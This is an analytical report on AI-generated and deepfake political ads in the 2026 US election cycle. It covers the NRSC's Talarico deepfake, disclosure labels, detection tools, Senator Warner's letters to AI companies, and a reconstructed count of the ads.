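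The review also used detection software, including Hive Moderation, a free online tool that estimates how likely it is that AI made an image or clip. For the Hunt ad, Hive and Gemini indicated a 99% probability that it was AI-generated. This number is the software's own estimate and does not measure how often the software is wrong about campaign ads. Hive only accepts videos shorter than 20 seconds, so checking the 30-second Hunt ad takes at least two uploads. The guide recommends testing sections separately even for shorter videos, because AI may have made only part of a video.

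Gemini can also check for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google adds to content from its AI tools. Finding the watermark is better evidence than a judgement about how an image looks, so the result for Crockett's crowd is fairly strong. Failing to find it means little, because Gemini cannot recognize content from other companies' tools, and a campaign could avoid the check by using one of those. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, offers a voice detector with the same limitation, and the guide calls audio the hardest format to check.

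Gardel had firmer evidence about the Orr video. The clothes and setting closely matched an interview Orr had given to a Waco newspaper four years earlier, but her teeth were a different shape and her lips were out of sync with the voice. Comparing a suspicious video with the original is a good way to expose a deepfake of a real person, but it could not have helped with Crockett's crowd because there was no original.

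### The NRSC's deepfake of James Talarico

On 11 March, eight days after Talarico won his primary, the NRSC released an 85-second deepfake of him. Dale reported in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate* that the committee had never before shown a fake candidate talking so realistically for so long.

A narrator introduces "a dramatic reading of James Talarico's most memorable tweets". The fake Talarico, in a blazer and open-collared shirt, then reads five excerpts while a second voice echoes phrases such as "white men" and "white boy". The posts appear on screen and cover his mouth as he reads, according to The Bulwark's *How to Counter the GOP’s AI Psyops*. Whether or not the NRSC intended this, viewers who could see his lips might notice that the picture and sound don't match.

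All five posts are real, and four are from 2021. In those four, Talarico calls radicalized white men "the greatest domestic terrorist threat in our country", announces that his office has added pronouns to its business cards, says that "in my faith, God is non-binary", and says he could have been radicalized himself. In the fifth, from 2013, he remembers attending a Planned Parenthood march as a teenager.

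The reactions between the posts are invented. The transcript the NRSC published with the ad includes "So true, so true", "Oh I love this one too!", "Oh this one is touching" and "Should have been a preacher". It prints both the reactions and the posts in the same way, under the name "AI James Talarico", and the accompanying press release says the video shows him "reading his own words".

These additions make Talarico seem delighted in 2026 with everything he wrote years before, when he actually had some second thoughts. According to The Texas Tribune, he had just told The New York Times that he stood by the principles behind his posts but "probably would have said them differently". He had also explained that he meant the line about God to be "provocative" and that his point was that "God is beyond gender". A voter could reasonably dislike the posts even with this context.

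The ad also leaves out what prompted the first post and breaks up the thread it came from. Talarico wrote it after three mass shootings that had targeted Black, Latino and Asian Americans. His next post linked to an article about a Department of Homeland Security report from Trump's first term that found white supremacist extremists were the deadliest domestic terror threat. In the same thread he wrote, "There but for the grace of God go I," and said that as a white man he was "susceptible to the same radicalization". The NRSC's version moves this passage to after the posts about transgender people, where it is no longer clear which radicalization he means. A sympathetic remark about how young men become extremists then sounds like a comment on white people in general.

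### The label on the Talarico video

The words "AI GENERATED" are on the screen for almost the whole ad. They appear in small text in the bottom right corner for about three seconds near the beginning, and return to that size and darkness for the last five seconds. In between, while the fake Talarico talks and viewers most need the disclaimer, the text is smaller and fainter.

Hany Farid, the forensics expert who called the video "hyper-realistic", did not think most people would immediately know it was fake. He told Dale that the label did not come close to proper disclosure, because people scrolling through X or YouTube would not notice it. He had missed it himself the first time. KSL apparently missed it too, since its report *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* states that the ad had no disclosure.

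Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, saw the label as a sign that campaigns were starting to treat AI as something they could use openly "as long as viewers are told what they're seeing". Her observation is compatible with Farid's, because the NRSC announced its use of AI in a press release, which reporters read but most voters don't. Farid also raised an objection that a bigger label would not resolve. He said that even if the posts are real, watching the candidate read them "lands differently" and can reasonably count as deceptive.

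A community note on X, a correction that users can add to a post, described the video as a deepfake and "not Talarico speaking". The note was "Proposed by an experimental AI contributor", according to The Dallas Express' *Chatbots, Deepfakes, And Super PACs*. The part of the note that The Dallas Express quoted also said that the ad "uses his real past statements" but did not mention the invented reactions.

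### How the two sides responded

Joanna Rodriguez of the NRSC said Democrats were "panicking after hearing James Talarico's own words". A source familiar with the committee's thinking told Dale that AI was a "consistently effective" way to draw attention to opponents' statements, and that the NRSC had merely "visualize[d]" the posts. The source gave no evidence that AI was effective. Republicans had been circulating the same quotations on social media for a week, so the posts would have reached many voters without a deepfake.

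Talarico's spokesman, JT Ennis, said that his Republican opponents were "making deepfake AI videos to mislead Texans". In an earlier reply to the Washington Examiner, he had called the ad one of their "stale attacks" and said that Cornyn, Paxton and their wealthy backers were scared of Talarico. Ennis did not dispute the posts or say which lines were fake in either statement. That may have been sensible, since identifying the invented lines would also have meant confirming the real ones, but it left reporters to correct the ad.

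The advocacy group Public Citizen wanted such ads banned. Its co-president said in Common Dreams' *'This Should Be Illegal'* that voters have "no realistic way" to know they are seeing a fake. That slightly overstates the problem for a labelled ad if Farid is right about the label, and overstates it more if he is wrong. Seth Chandler, a law professor at the University of Houston, thought the video was lawful. He argued, "They are not falsifying what he said," which is true of the posts but not of the reactions. According to Fox 26 Houston's *Cornyn campaign targets Paxton with AI-generated ‘Love Shack’ parody ad*, the state's ban on political deepfakes did not apply because it covers only state races.

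Other sponsors later made fake versions of Talarico. Citizens for Sanity showed one with a "God is nonbinary" sign around his neck in June, and Paxton's campaign made another in the autumn.

### "Love Shack" and the runoff

Cornyn's campaign answered Paxton's dance ad on 17 March with an AI-generated music video set to a parody of the B-52s' 1989 hit "Love Shack". An animated Paxton drives a convertible with two women whose faces are hidden behind black squares marked "Mistress #1" and "Mistress #2". The song has him taking an Uber to the Love Shack, a reference to records from his 2023 impeachment trial showing that he had used an Uber account under the name "Dave P." to visit a woman he was allegedly having an affair with. The trial ended in acquittal. Paxton's wife filed for divorce in 2025 and accused him of adultery.

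The ad repeated an accusation from February, when a narrator in one of Cornyn's television ads said that Paxton "cheated on his wife", as The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. AI let the campaign turn the charge into a comic scene without hiring actors or finding footage. The loudest complaint was about the music. The B-52s said that they had not approved the use of their song and demanded an end to its use "in this tasteless and illegal way", according to *Artificial Intelligence Is Taking Over Political Campaigns* (Caldwell, 2026). Cornyn's campaign would not comment on the band's demand or on its use of AI. KSL reports that the ad had no AI disclosure, but the same sentence contains the mistaken claim about the NRSC video, so the lack of a disclosure needs confirmation.

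On 25 March, Texans for a Conservative Majority, the main super PAC supporting Cornyn, also released an AI-generated ad. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate its ads with a candidate. The ad shows a fake Paxton swiping through a dating app and accuses him of distributing state grants to left-wing causes. It depicts the recipients with AI: transgender activists, immigrants with tattooed faces who want to avoid deportation, protesters with blue and purple hair, and a Soviet soldier. A small disclaimer at the end says that the sponsor made the ad with generative AI, but that "Ken Paxton's behavior is 100% real." *Vicious attack ad drops as Texas Republicans sling AI slop* (2026), a news report reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, gives the fullest description.

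That disclaimer is clearer than most, but it also serves as a campaign message, because it discloses the use of AI and then affirms the accusations. The grant recipients appear without a similar disclaimer, although the people on screen do not exist and much of the persuasion depends on their appearance. A viewer who accepts that the dating app scene is a joke could still believe that Paxton's office funded people who look like that.

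Paxton posted another AI-generated ad on 7 April, during a Senate recess. It shows a fake Cornyn sitting on a beach and going down a water slide, with the claim that Trump's agenda is "on hold because John Cornyn is on spring break". It ends by proposing to give him "a permanent vacation". Cornyn's spokesperson told the Washington Examiner (*AG Paxton says it’s time for Cornyn’s ‘permanent vacation’ in new ad*) that the senator was travelling around Texas and had events in five cities that week. Cornyn was away from Washington, but Paxton's campaign made up the beach holiday.

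In the runoff's largest reported ad purchases, Texans for a Conservative Majority spent $4.5 million on an ad about Paxton's handling of a child trafficking case, and one of Cornyn's fundraising committees booked $2.1 million of airtime for an ad with mugshots of alleged sex offenders. Nothing in The Texas Tribune's descriptions suggests that either ad used AI. Cornyn's side outspent Paxton's by about 17 to one before the primary and, as of mid-May, by more than four to one in the runoff. John Thomas, a Republican strategist who was not working on the race, said that advertising has less effect in a runoff because runoff voters "probably have strong opinions" already. A recent survey had found only 7% of voters undecided.

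Trump endorsed Paxton a week before the vote. Paxton then won 63.8% of more than 1.38 million votes (Schneider, 2026, *Ken Paxton cruises to big win against incumbent Sen. John Cornyn*), and Cornyn became the first Republican senator from Texas to lose his party's nomination. Given the wide margin and Trump's late endorsement, there is little reason to think that the AI-generated ads showing a dancing senator or a cartoon convertible decided the race.

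## The March 2026 count of at least 15 ads and Senator Warner's letters

On 22 March 2026, five days after Cornyn released "Love Shack", NBC News reported that at least 15 AI-generated campaign ads had appeared since November. The count was NBC's, not Senator Mark Warner's, though it also appeared in coverage of letters about deepfakes that he had sent to 17 technology companies.

### The source of the number

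Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, dated his letters 16 March, six days before NBC News published its review. Warner (2026) sent the companies the same text, which contains no count of ads and no example from the 2026 campaign. There is also no count in his office's press release, *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026), or in the report on the letters by MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

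Biometric Update's *Senator presses tech platforms to crack down on deepfakes before midterms* states that at least 15 ads with AI-generated content "have aired" since November. The figure follows a paraphrase of Warner's warning about weak federal safeguards, but it is the site's own statement, and the site gives no source. The article also places "Love Shack" in the previous week, so it probably came out no earlier than NBC's review, which is the most likely origin of the figure.

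The word "aired" is misleading, since Shortsleeve's "radio ad" was posted on Instagram. Biometric Update also reports that campaigns had used AI in races from school boards to governorships. The only known school board ad is the Ohio video, which the candidates posted on 28 October, so either the count starts a little before November or the statement about races covers a wider group of ads.

### Rebuilding the count

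News reports and statements by politicians and party committees point to 18 AI-generated ads between 1 November 2025 and 22 March 2026. Thirteen come from Texas, Massachusetts and Virginia. Three come from Georgia, where Collins's deepfake of Ossoff drew more national attention than the other two.

The NRSC released the first of these in December 2025. In "Team Ossoff", AI-generated announcers introduce AI-generated videos of undocumented immigrants recently charged with or convicted of violent crimes. The announcers wrongly claim that Ossoff wants these people on his "team", as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) explained. The NRSC timed the ad for the SEC Championship, a college football game in Atlanta. Both the ad and its press release disclosed the use of AI, but a story on the conservative site Newsmax the next day did not mention it, so people who learned about the ad there could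 have missed the disclosure however large the label in the video was.

The other Georgia ad came from Greg Dolezal, a Republican state senator running for lieutenant governor. He posted AI-generated scenes that falsely presented Sharia law as a threat to the state, according to OECD's *Georgia Senator Uses AI to Create Islamophobic Campaign Ad, Sparks Backlash* (2026), an entry in an online monitor of AI incidents. The entry has an AI-generated summary, which is enough to establish that the ad existed but doesn't mention whether it had a label.

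| Date | Race | Sponsor | Use of AI | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Nov 2025 | Georgia, US Senate | Mike Collins (R) | Deepfake of Jon Ossoff | Small disclaimer, hidden by a caption on phones |
| Dec 2025 | Georgia, US Senate | NRSC (R) | Announcers and immigrants | Small disclaimer |
| 11 Dec 2025 | Texas, US Senate | Jasmine Crockett (D) | Crockett and Trump as babies | YouTube label |
| 16 Jan 2026 | Texas, US Senate | Ken Paxton (R) | Cornyn and Crockett dancing | Tiny text at the end |
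| 20 Jan 2026 | Massachusetts, governor | Brian Shortsleeve (R) | Cloned voice of Maura Healey | None |
| By 22 Mar 2026 | Massachusetts, governor | Brian Shortsleeve (R) | Two videos: Healey as the Grinch, Healey with red eyes | None |
| 19 or 21 Jan 2026 | Texas, US Senate | John Cornyn (R) | Wesley Hunt with a Pomeranian | None |
| 8 Feb 2026 | Texas, US Senate | Jasmine Crockett (D) | Crowd of supporters | None reported |
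| By 19 Feb 2026 | Texas, state House | Kat Wall (R) | Deepfakes of Orr, Putin and Xi | Spoken at the end |
| Feb 2026 | None (Virginia's governor was not on the ballot) | Loudoun County Republicans | Three ads against Abigail Spanberger | None reported |
| By 3 Mar 2026 | Georgia, lieutenant governor | Greg Dolezal (R) | Scenes about Sharia law | Unknown |
| Mar 2026 | Illinois, US House | Jesse Jackson Jr. (D) | Bobby Rush's voice strengthened | Unknown |
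| 11 Mar 2026 | Texas, US Senate | NRSC (R) | Deepfake of James Talarico | Small, mostly faint text |
| 9–15 Mar 2026 | Unknown | NRSC (R) | Video of an unnamed US senator | Unknown |
| 17 Mar 2026 | Texas, US Senate | John Cornyn (R) | Paxton in the "Love Shack" video | Reportedly none |

Three of these entries are less certain than the others. The only evidence for the video of the unnamed senator is a sentence in the press release from Warner's office. Wall's ad could date from before November, because The Texas Tribune found it in a review of five months of ads and didn't give its date. A parody channel made the baby video, and Crockett may only have shared it. Without these three, the total would be 15.

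The choice of what to include changes the total too:

| Counting rule | Total | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Every ad in the table | 18 | |
| Similar ads by one sponsor count once | 15 | The three Spanberger ads become one, and so do Shortsleeve's two videos |
| Paid ads only | 13 at most | See below |
| Still images count too | 18 to 21 | Cornyn's three Halloween monsters count only if he posted them after October |
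| Ads from October 2025 count too | 22 | Adds Cuomo's two ads, the Schumer deepfake and the Ohio video |
| Other known ads from 2025 count too | 26 | Adds ads by Gottheimer, Spadea and Stefanik's Democratic challenger, and the NRSC's ad against Janet Mills |

Two different ways of counting these ads give 15, but neither is good evidence of how NBC News reached its number. NBC News may have left out some of these ads and included others that are not listed here.

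The limit for paid ads comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, which by 28 May had traced spending on 33 AI-generated ads in the 2026 cycle. Twenty of them had premiered since the beginning of April, leaving 13 from before then. Some of those 13 may have run before November or in the last days of March, so the project could have found well under 13 paid ads for NBC's period. It had probably missed some paid ads as well. A more exact figure isn't possible because most reports on the 18 ads don't make clear whether the sponsor paid to distribute them.

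### Gaps in the list

Seven of the 18 ads come from Texas. Its Senate primaries were expensive and bitter, but a Texas newspaper also searched the candidates' ads for AI. A similar search in Michigan or North Carolina might have found more there.

The NRSC's output suggests that the list is incomplete. By mid-April the committee had made more than half a dozen AI-generated ads against Democrats, including a video game-style ad about Michigan's Senate candidates, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). The table includes only three NRSC ads, and the earlier ones against Schumer and Mills bring the total to five, though the committee may have released some of the others after 22 March.

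Fifteen of the 18 ads had Republican sponsors, though reporters may have looked harder at Republicans once the NRSC began making deepfakes. Other evidence points to a real difference between the parties. Axios reported that Democrats, "with few exceptions", had not been using AI in ads. In the political consultants' March survey, 64% of Republican consultants used AI at work every day, compared with 49% of Democrats. The Democratic National Committee had barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, although it allowed Gemini. Republicans also had the White House's AI videos as an example. Collins defended his deepfake of Ossoff by saying, "Our team is doing it just like the White House."

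Five of the ads are known to have carried their own disclaimers, and Crockett's baby video had a label from YouTube. Reporters confirmed that four others had none. There is too little evidence to be sure about the remaining eight, so the list can't show what share of the ads had labels.

### The videos Warner's office cited

The letters' only examples come from 2024. Warner cited media manipulation, attributed to Russia, that targeted a vice-presidential candidate, and New Hampshire robocalls that imitated Joe Biden. He conceded that these had "largely failed" to affect the elections but argued that the technology had improved greatly since then.

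In the press release, Warner's office added two newer examples, AI-generated videos of a US senator and of a Senate candidate that it said the NRSC had released the week before. The candidate must be Talarico, since the deepfake of him had come out on 11 March. The senator's identity is unclear, because neither Warner's office nor Biometric Update, which also mentioned the NRSC's videos, gave a name.

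The office may have meant Schumer, whom the Washington Examiner named as an earlier target when it reported on the Talarico video. But the NRSC had released its known Schumer deepfake five months before, not the previous week. The office may have got the timing wrong, or the NRSC may have made another video that drew little coverage. The second explanation is plausible because a Reuters article in The Express Tribune on 28 March described the Talarico ad as one of three recent deepfakes by national Republicans, without identifying the other two.

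### What Warner asked the companies to do

Warner wrote to six general AI developers and technology companies (OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Cohere and xAI), five makers of image, video, voice or editing tools (Adobe, Canva, Midjourney, Synthesia and ElevenLabs) and six social media companies (Meta, TikTok US, Snap, Reddit, Pinterest and Bluesky). Some, such as Google and Meta, both make tools that generate media and run sites where people post it. The list does not name X, where the NRSC posts its videos, but it includes xAI, which has the same owner.

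Warner asked the toolmakers to attach prominent visible watermarks and "content credentials" to what their tools produce, and to require the same of companies that build products on their models. Content credentials are records embedded in a file that show where it came from and how it was made. He also asked the toolmakers to share their detection methods and set up rapid-response channels where news organizations could have suspicious media checked. For impersonation, he asked them to give victims a clear way to report it, and to look for it themselves and warn the people affected.

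Warner made ten requests of the platforms. Several matched his requests to toolmakers, such as sharing information about manipulated media and helping victims. He also wanted platforms to enforce clear rules on AI-generated media, check uploads for credentials and watermarks, and develop ways to detect fakes that had neither. He suggested a public database of media that broke the platforms' rules, so that journalists and researchers could track how manipulation campaigns spread.

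Some of these measures would have helped with the ads in the table. With a rapid-response channel, The Texas Tribune's reporter could have asked the toolmakers directly about unlabelled ads. If the software added a watermark, the sponsor would not decide the label's size, although someone could still crop it out. The NRSC had announced its use of AI in the Talarico video, so detection was not the problem. A platform could have acted against that video only if its rules prohibited attributing invented remarks to a real candidate, and Warner left the content of those rules to the companies.

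All these measures were voluntary. Warner called the industry's existing promises "imperfect and no substitute" for federal legislation, but said they were among the few meaningful protections available before the midterms. Those promises included the Tech Accord, which companies signed at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024 to counter deceptive AI in that year's elections. A 2025 Brennan Center review, cited by Biometric Update, found that the companies' policies after the accord were often vague, uneven and hard to evaluate.

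### How the companies responded

No direct replies to the March letters seem to be public. Warner invited the companies to commit publicly to his measures but set no deadline and asked no specific questions. He had been more demanding in May 2024, when he wrote to ask every signatory of the Tech Accord for details of what they were doing. That August the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2024) published responses from 20 companies and named four that had not responded. Nine of the 17 companies he wrote to in 2026 were among the 20.

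Several companies published election plans, which *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) compared in June. The plans cover part of what Warner wanted, but there is little evidence that his letters prompted them.

OpenAI said it was adding content credentials and Google's SynthID watermark to the media its tools generate, and it released a tool that checks images for both. It acknowledged that a determined person can remove these signals. Its rules left it unclear whether a consultant could use its tools to make a single attack ad. The election statement prohibited "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, which suggested that other campaign uses were acceptable, but the formal policy still banned any use for political campaigning.

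Google already put SynthID in everything its generative tools produced, and YouTube had opened its likeness detection tool to politicians. But Bernard found nothing in Google's election plans about preventing people from making deceptive videos with its tools. This concern applied less to Anthropic, because its models don't generate images, video or audio.

Meta's plans covered labels on AI-generated advertising and the detection of content credentials in ordinary posts, but did not mention safeguards on its image generator. That generator and xAI's Grok had both been permissive in the Tow Center's test the previous autumn. Microsoft had not updated its 2024 commitments, and xAI had no clear election policy.

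## Primary season ads, April to August 2026

Senate candidates in Texas had been using AI-generated ads against rivals in their own party since January. From April, candidates and outside groups did the same in primaries from Maine to Oregon, and some of the groups bought television time. By 28 May, sponsors had spent an estimated $19.7 million on the 33 AI-generated ads that the Wesleyan Media Project had found.

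### Super PACs in Kentucky's 4th District

In northern Kentucky, Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican who often broke with Trump, faced a primary challenge from Ed Gallrein, a retired Navy SEAL whom Trump had asked to run. In early April a super PAC supporting Massie, Kentucky 4th PAC, released an ad in which an AI-generated Gallrein flees a Trump rally and then a battlefield, where Trump stays to shoot at unseen enemies. "Woke Eddie Gallrein tucked his tail and ran," the narrator says. WKMS's *AI ‘deepfake’ ads attack Massie and Gallrein in northern Kentucky GOP primary* (2026) found no apparent disclosure that the ad used AI. The PAC had registered only in mid-March and had not yet reported any donors, so voters couldn't find out who had funded the ad.

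In early May, MAGA KY, a super PAC opposing Massie, released an ad with more realistic footage. A fake Massie holds hands with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ilhan Omar, two progressive Democrats in Congress, and checks into a hotel with them. The narrator says that Massie was "caught in a throuple". The narrator also says that he is "cheating with the squad on the America First movement" (WUKY, 2026). White text at the bottom reads, "This satirical ad was created with artificial intelligence."

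The narration makes it fairly clear that the affair stands for political disloyalty, but this would be much less clear to a viewer with the sound off. Some of the shots also imitate security camera footage, which people usually treat as evidence. Massie argued that the ad was ridiculous enough to backfire, but also that it was "an insult to older voters who don't know that AI exists", who would think he had really gone on the date. He could be right on both counts, since different viewers may react differently.

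Gallrein's spokesperson shared a statement from a veteran who called the foxhole ad a "Disneyland AI cartoon" and wanted Massie to take it down. Massie couldn't, because the ad belonged to an independent PAC. Gallrein had no power over MAGA KY's ad for the same reason. A candidate can therefore benefit from an ally's deepfake without having to defend it, unlike Collins and Cornyn, who released their own.

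By 11 May, MAGA KY had spent $5.6 million on ads and Kentucky 4th PAC had spent $4.6 million, according to AdImpact figures in Axios' *Inside the wild fight to oust a top GOP Trump critic* (2026). These sums cover all of the groups' ads, not only those made with AI. Gallrein won on 19 May. Michigan Public's *Endorsed by Trump, Ed Gallrein defeats Rep. Thomas Massie* (2026) reports that Trump had held a rally for Gallrein and recorded a video calling Massie "a total disaster". Given Trump's support, there is no good reason to credit the throuple ad with Gallrein's win.

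### Georgia, Alabama and Maryland

Candidates paid for such attacks themselves in Georgia's Republican primary for governor. Brad Raffensperger used AI in several ads to show his opponents firing guns wildly into the air and fighting each other with pugil sticks, padded poles used in military training. Burt Jones, who reached the 16 June runoff, released an ad made entirely with AI in which his opponent, Rick Jackson, shovels money into a furnace and inflates a hot-air balloon with his own breath, according to Axios. Jackson had in fact spent heavily on advertising, with more than $10 million in two weeks of May, compared with about $4 million for Jones.

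In Alabama's Republican runoff for lieutenant governor, Wes Allen released an ad in which an AI-generated raccoon claims to be the pet of his opponent, John Wahl. The raccoon says that it sleeps in Wahl's bed, and that he used a "fake ID to cheat in elections", refused to vote for Trump and celebrated Ramadan in a mosque. Like the Ohio school board video, the ad mixed obvious jokes with accusations presented as fact. The Washington Examiner traced the idea for the raccoon to a rumour that Wahl's fiancée had once kept one. Many people found the ad "creepy", and it did not catch on.

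In the Republican primary for governor of Maryland, Ed Hale's side used AI to make a still image that looked like a photograph of the Democratic governor, Wes Moore, hugging Hale's rival Dan Cox. Democrats had been running ads that called Cox "too conservative", which both Republican camps regarded as meddling in their primary. The image alluded to the suspicion that Moore preferred to face Cox. Cox called it "materially false", and the state Democratic Party's executive director called this use of AI "disgusting", according to The Banner (2026).

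### The fake Obama in Maine

The Maine ad with the fake Barack Obama and the pile of cash was very probably an attack on Bobby Charles, a candidate for governor. WGAN's *AI & Political Ads* describes an ad by "Jonathan Bush's super PAC" that used AI-generated scenes of Charles with Obama and Joe Biden to portray him as a Washington insider. Bush was competing with Charles for the Republican nomination.

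The sponsor was presumably Maine Dream Inc., a PAC that began advertising for Bush in April. The Bangor Daily News (2026) reported that one of its top funders was Todd Park, who co-founded Bush's health technology company and later became Obama's technology adviser. If so, a former Obama official helped pay for an ad in which a fake Obama's friendship was meant to put Republicans off. It is unclear how much the ad cost or whether it had a label.

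Charles's campaign used AI too, though less aggressively. It made an online game in which a cartoon Charles throws axes at a tree marked "Tax".

In mid-April the NRSC released a deepfake of Graham Platner, a Democrat running for Senate in Maine, shirtless and hunched over a laptop, reading real Reddit posts he had written 10 to 15 years earlier. As in the NRSC's Talarico video, the performance made old posts seem new. Platner had said he regretted the posts and had meant to get a rise out of people, according to the Bangor Daily News (2026), and he responded to the ad by warning that "AI is going to be abused". Caldwell mentions an AI watermark, apparently on this video.

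### "Vote for Cox" and other parodies in Michigan

In Michigan, a video showed AI-generated versions of several Republican candidates and party insiders saying "Vote for Cox" one after another, a pun on the surname of Mike Cox, who was running for governor. *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it* (Jackson, 2026) does not name the sponsor, so it is unclear whether the video came from a rival, a supporter or somebody with no stake in the race. Jackson also describes a fake conversation between Governor Gretchen Whitmer and Gavin Newsom, in which Newsom says that time flies "when you're getting rich off the taxpayers".

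Other Michigan videos had known sponsors. On 9 June Aric Nesbitt, a state senator running for the Republican nomination for governor, posted an AI-generated video on his campaign's Facebook page that shows Whitmer and other leading Democrats being attacked. Critics said it promoted political violence (Dailey, 2026, *Nesbitt AI campaign video showing Whitmer and other top Dems getting attacked*). This is probably the video Jackson describes, in which a Republican candidate chases Democrats with a tractor while "Free Bird" plays.

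Perry Johnson, another Republican in the race, released an ad that ends with an AI-generated Johnson tackling his rival John James on a golf course. He pulls off a mask of James's face and finds Jocelyn Benson, the leading Democratic candidate. "Well, that explains his votes," he says. Bridge Michigan noted that the AI-generated version of Johnson, who is 78, sometimes looked more like Al Pacino.

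Only one candidate had used Michigan's disclosure law in court. Matthew Bierlein, a Republican state representative who co-sponsored the law, credited it with preventing worse fakes. He thought the makers of the Cox video could easily have made the same people look real and say something damaging. The law's effect is hard to establish, because Massachusetts had no such law when Shortsleeve parodied Healey as the Grinch, and campaigns may choose parody simply because people share it.

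### Jonathan Lockwood's videos in Oregon

Jonathan Lockwood, a former legislative aide, sought the Republican nomination in Oregon's 5th Congressional District. Most ads in other primaries attacked the sponsor's immediate rivals, but Lockwood's best-known videos attacked Janelle Bynum, the Democrat who held the seat. In one, Bynum hands the keys to a girls' locker room to a drag queen and says, "Don't let me down." She wears an exaggerated McDonald's uniform, a reference to the several McDonald's restaurants she used to run. In another, Bynum, with claws, and Governor Tina Kotek, with glowing red eyes, menace terrified children in what seems to be a Satanic ritual.

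Lockwood posted the videos on his campaign's Facebook account without AI labels, and state officials later opened an investigation. *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026) reports that the ritual video had more than 300,000 views by 8 July. There is no report that he paid to distribute it. Bynum's and Kotek's representatives did not comment.

Commenters quickly recognized both videos as AI. Another post, which appeared to show rioters in black clothing swarming Trump supporters in Portland, was less absurd and could have misled more people. Protesters and Trump supporters have clashed in Portland before.

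Lockwood denied breaking the law and argued that it exempts satire. He lost the May primary to Patti Adair, a county commissioner who received 60% of the vote.

### Citizens for Sanity's six ads on James Talarico

On 9 June, two weeks after Paxton won the runoff in Texas, Citizens for Sanity announced a six-figure ad buy against Talarico, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026). The announcement featured the 15-second "Favorite Things" parody. The group posted six ads with AI-generated content over several days, but it isn't clear how the group divided the money among them.

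The song's claim that Talarico loves transgender children comes from a real interview. In 2023 a podcast host asked what he loved besides family and friends, and he named "the trans children who showed up yesterday at the State Capitol" to speak up for themselves. Citizens for Sanity turned this into a song about hormones and sex changes. Voters who had heard the original remark might find the song more believable, although Talarico never said the words he appears to sing.

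A second ad shows Talarico as a dishevelled street preacher with the "God is nonbinary" sign. "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist," he announces, while a woman hurries three children past him. In a third, he rolls out a mat at the border fence that reads "Everybody is welcome" as tattooed men with guns cheer. Talarico had actually said that the border should have "a giant welcome mat out front, and a lock on the door". Tuquero pointed out that Paxton and other critics had often left out the lock when they quoted him. The ad repeated that distortion and added AI-generated footage of the armed men and of Talarico, apparently pleased to see them.

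Another of the six ads doesn't rely on a fake Talarico. Two women discuss a new language called "Talarico", a joke about his having said "neighbors with a uterus" instead of "women". Citizens for Sanity could have used actors to the same effect, but that would have taken more time and money.

Tuquero does not mention an AI disclaimer on any of the ads, and the group did not answer her questions. Talarico's spokesman, JT Ennis, said that Paxton and "special interests in DC" were "distorting James Talarico's likeness with AI". On the day of the announcement, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, also posted an image of what looked like a female Talarico. According to Google's Gemini, Google's AI had edited or generated most or all of the image.

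### Democratic and non-partisan sponsors

In late May, 18% of the ads on the Wesleyan Media Project's list came from Democratic or liberal sponsors, and 12% came from sponsors with no obvious partisan leaning. Few of these ads received any news coverage. One exception was an ad from Harry Dunn, a Democratic candidate in Maryland's 5th District. It briefly shows AI-generated men in suits, labeled "Crypto" and "AIPAC" (the pro-Israel lobby), tossing golden basketballs into a carnival game. The ad is relatively harmless for an AI-generated attack, because a pro-cryptocurrency group really was spending money in the district and none of the men resembles a real person.

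Matt Dunlap, a Democrat running for Congress in Maine, attacked former governor Paul LePage with a website that mocks his ties to Florida in the style of the computer game *Where in the World Is Carmen Sandiego?* Dunlap's team built the site in less than a week with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, according to the Bangor Daily News. A website coded by an AI model isn't necessarily an AI-generated ad, but AI had the same appeal here as it does for video. Dunlap's campaign manager said he no longer had to "go to another consultant or developer and take weeks at a time".

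AI-generated ads also targeted Democrats in their own primaries. In New Jersey's 7th District, Real Change PAC mailed voters an AI-generated image of Rebecca Bennett, a Democratic candidate. Bennett said the image didn't look like her and advised the group to upgrade from "the freemium version of ChatGPT", States Newsroom reported. She had accused Republicans of funding the PAC so that the district's Republican congressman, Tom Kean Jr., would face a different opponent. Wesleyan's count would not include this ad because it was a mailer.

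A dispute in Michigan's 7th District shows how easily political advertisers could be accused of using AI. Michigan Values PAC spent $365,000 on cable ads that called Bridget Brink, a Democratic candidate and former ambassador, "Donald Trump's handpicked ambassador". A supporter of hers filed a complaint alleging that the PAC had used AI to put her picture in a folder Trump was holding. Brink went further and blamed a rival, Matt Maasdam, and his allies for "AI deepfakes". States Newsroom's *Brink attacks Maasdam after supporter files complaint over alleged AI use* (2026) describes how reporters tested the ad with two detection tools, neither of which found strong signs of AI. The tools can be wrong, but somebody could also have altered the folder with ordinary editing software, which would make the image just as fake. Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology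 Policy, said lawmakers should worry about the deception, whether it involves AI, Photoshop or an actor.

Some sponsors campaigned on issues. In April, the conservative group Virginians for Fair Maps released a video of a fake Abigail Spanberger burning down a barn. The barn stood for Virginia's democracy, which the narrator said she was destroying by supporting new congressional districts that favoured Democrats. Her office did not respond to Caldwell's request for comment.

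### Spencer Pratt and videos made by supporters

The most widely discussed AI videos of the spring promoted Spencer Pratt, a former reality television star running for mayor of Los Angeles, but did not come from a campaign. FiftyPlusOne mistakenly places him in the primary for governor of California. In the best-known video, Pratt is Batman and comes to save a ruined city from the mayor, Karen Bass, who is made up as the Joker. Governor Gavin Newsom, dressed as French royalty, eats cake. Jeb Bush, a former governor of Florida, called the video "maybe the best political ad of the year" (Fortune, 2026).

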